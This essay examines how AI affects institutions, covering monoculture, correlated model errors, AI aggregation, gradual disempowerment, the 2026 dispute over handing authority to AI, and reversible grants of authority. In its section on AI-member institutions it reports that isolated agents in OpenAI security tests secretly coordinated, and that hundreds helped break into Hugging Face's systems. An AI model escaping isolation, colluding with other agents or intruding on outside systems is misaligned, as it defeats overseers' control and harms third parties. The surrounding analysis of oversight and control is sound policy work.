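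Even for mathematics, the model assumes that everyone immediately knows how to use a new result. If the Fields medallists are right that AI can deliver answers without understanding, then until someone explains a proof, it adds less to people's general knowledge than its importance suggests. This objection will weaken if AI becomes good at explaining its proofs, or at applying them for people who don't understand them.

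AI output can also make later AI worse. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) models AI systems that lose accuracy and variety as they train on text generated by earlier versions. The harm depends on how severe the decline is and how strong an incentive people have to do the task without AI.

### Five judges and one source

A group can know a great deal and still decide badly if its members all rely on the same source. Suppose five judges vote on a case, and each is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time, because the group is wrong only when at least three judges are wrong. If all five copy one source that is right 80% of the time, the majority is also right 80% of the time.

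If the judges are now given an AI that is right 90% of the time, each judge who copies it becomes more accurate, but the majority may not, as the table shows.

| Judges who copy the AI | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
| None | 94.2% |
| One | 95.7% |
| Two | 94.4% |
| Three or more | 90.0% |

The AI is most useful to this panel as one vote out of five. Once three judges copy it, its answer decides every case, and the other two votes cannot change the result. The panel then makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases, compared with 58 for five unaided judges, although no judge has become less accurate. An AI that was right more than 94.2% of the time would be more accurate than the five unaided judges, so the argument for a panel weakens as AI improves.

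People who judge separately are often not fully independent, because they share prejudices. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) cites evidence that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. If people already share a prejudice, replacing them with one algorithm may sacrifice little independence.

### When every firm uses the same algorithm

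In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that this can do harm even under ordinary conditions. In their model, two firms hire in random order, each choosing one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own assessor or a shared algorithm that ranks candidates more accurately.

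The problem comes from the firm that hires second. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm gets the runner-up from a ranking that may be wrong, whereas with its own assessor it would get the favourite from a fresh look at the candidates.

The result requires that, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in either is better on average than that ranking's second choice. It also requires that a firm does better when its rival chooses less accurately and so leaves better people behind. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under these conditions, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the human assessors and that each firm does best to use, regardless of what its rival does, even though the two firms together hire worse people than if both had used assessors. This resembles Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's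 journey slower. An accurate enough algorithm avoids the problem because its second choice is the second-best candidate.

Later work suggests the loss is usually modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that shared advice does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. In *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), results improve greatly when firms consider which candidates their rivals will interview, rather than all inviting the top scorers.

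Raghavan has also become less worried about monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. They are more concerned that a monoculture will stop exploring. If a good option does badly early on by chance, everyone who shares the same information will abandon it, whereas separate groups may give it another chance. In their simulations of 1,000 choices between two options, separate groups were more likely to produce enough information to identify the better one.

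They also found that simulated firms could keep much of the benefit of variety by averaging their separate estimates of each candidate into one shared score. The firms hired slightly better people this way than when each used only its own estimate. Sharing the final score did no harm because it combined many independent assessments. But a firm that closes its assessment team to save money can no longer contribute to the average.

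### How similar the models are

Buying AI from different companies does not guarantee independent answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. If three forecasters are equally good and their errors have a correlation of 0.77, averaging their forecasts reduces the mean squared error by only about 15%, compared with 53% if the correlation were 0.2.

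Legal questions show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote. Some of the 15 were probably weak, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap.

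These measurements depend on what the researchers count as a coincidence. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the answers of 72 language models to 14,042 questions. Once they allowed for some questions being harder than others, most of the unexplained agreement disappeared. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' mistakes, so they could not tell whether a set of questions was hard or all the models shared a blind spot.

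When a hospital chooses a second AI, how much its errors overlap with the first system's matters more than why they overlap. If both systems miss the same cancers, the second is poor value, whether those cancers are hard to see or the developers used similar training data.

Similar wording is not a reliable sign of similar thinking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) examines code that contestants submitted to Kaggle, a data science competition website. The text of the code had become more alike, but there was no evidence that contestants' approaches to the problems had converged.

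### One large aggregator or several local ones

AI can also reduce independence by learning from opinions that it helped to form. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model people who repeatedly average their own beliefs with those of the people they listen to. An AI aggregator trains on everyone's beliefs and reports a summary, which people then average in as well. It updates according to

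new output = ρ × old output + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of current beliefs.

A low ρ means that the AI updates quickly. The majority and minority in the population each listen mostly to their own group, so members of the majority already repeat one another's views. An AI that updates quickly trains on these repeated views and passes them back to the population. When ρ is below a certain value, practically no choice of training weights improves on having no AI across all the levels of segregation and AI use that the model considers, but some choices do when ρ is above that value.

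The paper then compares this global aggregator with local ones. Each group has first-hand information about one topic, and each local aggregator trains only on the group that knows its topic. People end up closer to the truth on both topics than they would with no aggregator. Replacing the local aggregators with a global one makes learning worse on at least one topic, because a single set of training weights can't favour both groups.

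Real institutions may struggle to apply this, because someone has to know in advance which group is well informed. The comparison also leaves out differences in data quality, which are a practical problem for local systems. For example, a regional hospital's AI might see too few cases of a rare disease to learn anything about it.

Pooling always helps in one of Acemoglu's models but can do harm in the other, because people pool different things in each. In the knowledge-collapse model, they pool new observations from their own work. In the other, a global aggregator pools beliefs, many of which already reflect the same observations or the AI's own earlier output. Institutions should therefore share evidence as widely as they can and be more careful about sharing conclusions.

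### Choosing among practical measures

| Measure | What it protects | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several AI suppliers | Variety of AI errors | Extra licences and testing | Models from different companies often fail together |
| Blind first opinions | Independence of human judgement | Time on each case | Adds nothing to common knowledge unless someone shares it |
| Protected research time | Flow of new human knowledge | Salaries | Staff may keep the results to themselves |
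| Open case records | Access to what others have learned | Removing private details | Suppliers can train on the records too |

Buying AI systems from several suppliers is the easiest safeguard to adopt, but its value is also the easiest to overrate, because the systems may make the same errors. A hospital can check for shared errors by testing two systems on 1,000 scans whose correct readings it already knows. Suppose each system gets 100 wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about ten scans, and the second system would expose about 90 of the first one's errors. If both are wrong on 60, the second exposes only 40.

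*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models from the same developer and between models that were individually accurate, so two accurate systems may add less variety than a buyer expects. Buyers could shortlist candidates with a method from Tieman and Markou (2026), *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, which measures how much structure two models' answers share by compressing the texts together. The least similar pairs had about half as much excess shared failure as the most similar, but they still failed together more often than chance would predict. Developers could eventually help by training accurate systems whose errors don't coincide, which is the aim of *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026).

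Blind first opinions are a better choice where a panel decides. Members record their views before they see the AI's answer or one another's, which avoids the case in the bottom row of the judges' table. A court or grant committee that already pays several people for their opinions would waste most of that money if they all started from the same AI summary.

Unlike these two measures, protected research time creates new knowledge, because it pays people for the public signal that they otherwise produce only as a by-product. A hospital could give 40 senior doctors half a day a week, the equivalent of four full-time posts, to investigate cases where the AI was wrong or treatment had an unexpected result, and to publish what they find. It would then be paying Robbins's senior experts for this work instead of relying on their goodwill.

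Open case records make that work useful beyond one hospital. A good record would contain the original evidence, the person's first opinion, the AI's advice and the outcome. Keeping these separate would let researchers and developers learn from what people observed without mistaking the AI's earlier answers for new evidence. A hospital has little reason to prepare such records, because it pays the cost while others get most of the benefit. A regulator or public funder would probably have to require and fund them.

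## Deciding how much authority AI should have

Blind first opinions and independent suppliers are useful only if people and AI keep sharing decisions. Some critics want institutions to keep AI out of their decisions, while some AI developers expect AI to take over most of them. An institution between these positions must decide how much authority to give AI, and it must be able to take that authority back.

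### The claim that AI destroys institutions

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as courts, universities and the press. They argue that an institution survives only if people inside and outside it believe in its purpose and competence. It earns that belief through clear roles, reasons that people can examine, and rules that its members can question and slowly change.

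Hartzog and Silbey then turn to AI's affordances, the uses that its design encourages. They argue that three of these do harm even when people use AI as intended. One is that AI encourages people to hand over skilled work, which harms the institution whether AI does the work well or badly. If AI does it well, employers cut staff, and the know-how that employees pass on to each other is lost. If AI does it badly, somebody has to repair the damage.

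AI also removes the chance to object to moral choices. When an insurer uses software to decide which medical bills to pay, the software's developers have already made those choices, and patients can't see them. Hartzog and Silbey contrast such software with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 disobeyed orders by not reporting a computer's warning of American missiles. The warning turned out to be false. They think software can't show that kind of courage, because it has nothing to lose and no reason to disobey.

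Finally, AI isolates people, who talk less to colleagues and get less practice at handling disagreement. Hartzog and Silbey cite a study of people who had received poor AI-generated work from a colleague, in which 54% then thought the colleague less creative and 50% thought the colleague less capable. An institution that has lost its experts, its internal arguments and its members' respect for one another can't adapt. The public stops believing in it, and it fails.

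This argument establishes that institutions produce more than accurate decisions. A court that passed better sentences without giving reasons would have lost something that no accuracy test measures. The argument does not establish Hartzog and Silbey's claim that the damage is inevitable once AI is everywhere. In the Turkish school experiment, two chatbots used the same model, and the one that withheld answers did far less harm, so the effect depends on design choices that institutions can influence.

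Some other steps in the argument are weaker. Hartzog and Silbey write that AI "can only look backwards" and rarely produces original ideas, but nine months after their paper appeared, OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Petrov is also an unusually favourable example of human discretion, whereas Kentucky's judges used theirs mainly to return to old habits.

### Compared with what?

In an abstract reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, argues that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with institutions as they should work rather than as they do. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for the legal journal Jotwell in 2026, highlights Perlman's example of legal help. Imperfect AI advice looks poor beside a competent lawyer's, but many people can't get a lawyer, and their alternative is no advice.

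Perlman shows that Hartzog and Silbey have not proved their conclusion, because a fault in AI counts against using it only if the alternative is better. The Robodebt and Dutch childcare affairs show how bad the alternative can be. But asking whether the alternative is better does not show that AI improves any institution, and a careless answer could mislead. For example, a law firm that compares the year before it adopted AI with the year after will see faster work but miss a shortage of experienced lawyers that arrives a decade later.

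Horwitz describes the disagreement as one between ordinary cost-benefit analysis and the precautionary principle, which recommends avoiding a catastrophic and irreversible risk even if it is unproven. Cost-benefit analysis works well when an institution can notice a mistake and recover from it, and precaution makes more sense when it can't.

### What it costs to keep a weaker decision-maker

If AI decides better than people do, keeping a person in charge means accepting avoidable errors. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an article for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) reports that supporters of handing over more decisions often mention self-driving cars. They argue that once statistics show these cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all, and some consider it unethical to refuse.

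Suppose a health service makes 200,000 routine decisions a year. AI alone gets 2% of them wrong, and doctors who see its advice get 3% wrong. Many experiments have found that when AI is a better judge than people, it also does better alone than people do with its advice. Keeping the doctors in charge would mean 2,000 extra errors a year. The patients affected will probably never learn that the AI would have decided correctly, so they have no reason to complain.

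Average error rates leave out the risk that AI fails everywhere at once. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of a hidden fault that adds errors in 20% of cases for the whole year, or 40,000 errors. This risk adds an expected 2,000 errors a year, which cancels the AI's advantage. If monthly audits caught the fault within a month, it would add only about 3,300 errors, and its chance would have to reach 60% a year to cancel the advantage. Good auditing therefore strengthens the case for handing decisions to AI, and an institution that doesn't audit its AI can't tell whether that case holds.

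### Legitimacy and accountability

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, briefly makes the argument from legitimacy in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He doubts the claim, which advocates of autocracy have made for millennia, that it produces better decisions than democracy. But he argues that even if this were true, people should not give up self-determination for efficiency. He applies the same reasoning to government by AI.

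This argument is strongest for decisions that bind people who can't refuse them. Hartzog and Silbey imagine a person who receives a tax bill for $100,000 because of an AI system whose reasoning the tax office can't explain. The bill may be correct, but the person can't check it, and the office has given them no reason to accept it. A patient, by contrast, mostly wants the doctor or the software to find the tumour.

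A related objection is that voters can't punish software the way they can remove a minister. Institutions can partly restore accountability by making a person or company answer for the AI's mistakes. Legitimacy is harder to provide by contract, so the need for it sets a firmer limit on what AI should decide.

### Losing influence one decision at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI seizing power. Economies and states serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Another reason is that they depend on people's work, so they can't neglect people's basic needs for long without failing.

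AI could weaken people's influence over both companies and governments. Pay for work has been around 60% of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. If AI does most of the work, people would earn less and have less influence over what companies produce, and strikes would be less effective. A state that relies on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that insist on close human oversight would lose business to those that don't, and the winners could spend their profits on lobbying against restrictions. People might stay rich while they lose influence, or they might eventually struggle to afford land, energy and food.

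Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes a similar process in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay that gives Ball's own views, not the company's. Ball argues that if human managers only slow a business down, competition will push them to give up control. Ball opposes this outcome. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports Ball's view that the AI industry has come to expect it because people think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

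Dependence on workers restrains power. For example, a government that needs 5,000 officers to carry out a harsh policy has to find 5,000 people willing to do it, and any of them can object, resign or talk to a journalist. If AI carries out the policy, the government might need only 20 officers.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI will progress without interruption. That assumption looks reasonable after the advances of 2026. It is less certain that citizens will lose political influence, because they can still vote and could act before they lose much of it. Kulveit and colleagues argue from theory and do not measure how far the process has gone.

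Approving AI tools one at a time can leave people with little say, even if each approval is sensible. To watch for this, a government could report every year what share of its decisions no person made.

### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026, executives at AI companies argued publicly about handing over authority to AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that on 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called it "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer in exchange for all their agency and control.

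On 25 November, Axios reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people. The report cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

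The article also cited a February interview in which Amodei favoured letting AI take over decisions where lives or safety are at stake. According to the article, he had described many other cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions than AI would.

Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He called handing government to AI "a terrible idea" and said he had mixed views on automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He would consider limits where AI builds its own successors or where jobs disappear too fast. He also accepted that people may want to keep doing some things that AI does better. He thought no single body should settle all these questions. He accused some other chief executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products.

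None of the executives in this exchange argued for letting AI govern. The Axios report is evidence of what some Anthropic employees think, not of company policy or Amodei's own position. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds Amodei's denial consistent with his earlier public statements. Mowshowitz complains that no AI company has a stable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligent AI, and that the only real alternative is not to build it.

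Some people who expect humanity to hand authority over to AI do not welcome it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity. The employee said this was not the outcome he preferred, but that it was better than everyone dying.

Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is clear for cars and drugs, but many institutional decisions involve both. Deciding a benefit claim is a task, but it also exercises state power over someone who can't go elsewhere. An agency that automated every such task would hand over much of its governing to AI, even if ministers still signed the policies.

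### The proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that people must always retain control over AI systems. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his plan for an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, with four parts:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in
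- developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors can't get hold of it

Burnham hopes that leaders of the G20 group of large economies will agree the compact in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed technical standards before then. US support is doubtful. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

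The compact is aimed mainly at companies that develop the most powerful AI, and hospitals and courts would still make most of their own choices. Its first part calls for people to be able to notice trouble and step in, which doesn't require them to make every decision. Selective automation could meet that standard if someone audits the automated cases and can switch the system off.

### Rules for institutions with AI members

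People find it harder to step in when many AI agents work together. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation during OpenAI's internal security tests found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents helped break into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to learn about the test.

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) uses this incident to argue that making each agent safe is not enough, because the rules connecting agents also shape what they do together. It proposes seven principles drawn from research on human institutions and applies them to science done by AI agents.

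| Principle | Example in AI-run science | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal contributions | An agent's operator earns the right to submit papers by providing reviews | Superficial reviews, or operators who trade favours |
| Accountable authority | Editors keep their powers only if they perform well, and authors can appeal | Established editors accumulate power |
| Separate functions | One process judges whether a finding is sound, another how much attention it deserves | Poor coordination between the two |
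| Independent perspectives | Reviewers use different models and record their views separately | Different models share the same errors |
| Criticism and correction | Agents earn rewards for replicating and challenging published work | Too many pointless or strategic challenges |
| Human direction | People set the research goals, and agents choose the methods | Agents chase measurable progress and neglect the rest |
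| Learning and adaptation | People compare different rules and revise them | Agents develop informal habits that get round the rules |

These are hypotheses, since nobody knows whether rules that work for people will work for agents that their operators can copy or replace. Törnberg therefore proposes experiments in which populations of the same models get the same tasks and resources but differ in one rule, such as whether reviewing is compulsory or voluntary.

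Experiments on rules for AI authority would measure capability and alignment separately, because a rule might improve one and damage the other. Researchers could measure capability by testing whether agents find known errors in manuscripts or solve problems with checkable answers. They would measure alignment by testing whether agents keep to their authorised goals and resist unauthorised coordination. The experiments could not show whether the goals themselves were legitimate, so people would still have to decide that.

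This comparison would be better controlled than most studies of human institutions. It would still require many separate populations, because 1,000 agents influencing one another under one rule are closer to one observation than to 1,000 independent ones. Hospitals and courts would also need experiments that include people, whose attention and incentives differ from those of AI agents. Törnberg has built an experimental journal for AI agents, MoltJournal, that applies five of the principles. He runs it himself, so independent researchers should test whether it works.

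### Granting authority that can be taken back

An institution deciding whether to give AI more authority should first ask which of the AI's mistakes it could undo. A benefits agency can later pay a claim it wrongly refused, but it can't undo an eviction that the refusal caused. It could therefore let AI approve claims on its own well before it lets AI refuse them.

The handover also has to be reversible. Suppose the benefits office that needs 28 officers to check 1,000 claims a day keeps only ten, who can handle 360. If it has to switch the AI off, its backlog will grow by 640 claims a day and reach 12,800 after 20 working days. Before it extends the AI's authority, the office should decide how large a backlog it could tolerate and keep enough trained officers to stay below that limit.

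Neither the supplier nor the manager whose budget benefits should decide whether to extend an AI tool's authority. The body that originally approved the tool is a better choice. Authority can also grow without a decision, as it would if Northwestern's radiologists gradually stopped editing the AI's drafts. An institution could agree in advance to check whether officers still read the files if, for example, they change fewer than 1% of the AI's answers for three months. If officers have stopped reading the files, the institution would then formally decide who should make the decisions.

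To justify extending the AI's authority to a new type of case, the agency could run the AI on those cases without acting on its answers, and compare them with carefully verified ones. If the AI makes no serious errors in 3,000 cases, the agency can be 95% confident that its true rate of serious errors is below about one in 1,000.

Withdrawing authority from an AI should require less evidence than granting it, because waiting for certainty exposes more people to a fault. Suppose an agency audits 200 random decisions a week from an AI that normally gets 2% wrong, and suspends it after any week with ten or more errors. At its normal error rate, the AI would be suspended by chance about once every two and a half years. If the error rate jumped to 8%, the AI would have a 96% chance of being suspended in the first week.

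AI's authority should also expire unless the approving body renews it. Supporters of a system would then have to show that it should continue, instead of critics having to prove that it should stop. An outside body that had to renew Robodebt every year would have had at least two occasions to ask about the tribunal's rulings before the government abandoned averaging.

Renewing an AI system's authority takes work, and it can become a formality if the same people sign the same form each year. Canada's government has registered more than 400 AI systems. If each renewal took five working days, renewing them all every year would require about nine full-time staff, which a national government can afford. A smaller body could renew authority over hard-to-reverse decisions every year and other authority every three years.

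An expiry date on the AI's authority is little use if nobody is left who can do the work, because the agency will then have to renew that authority whatever the evidence shows. Each renewal should include a trial in which officers handle a share of the claims without AI. If they can't, the agency should train or hire more of them before it gives the AI anything else to decide.
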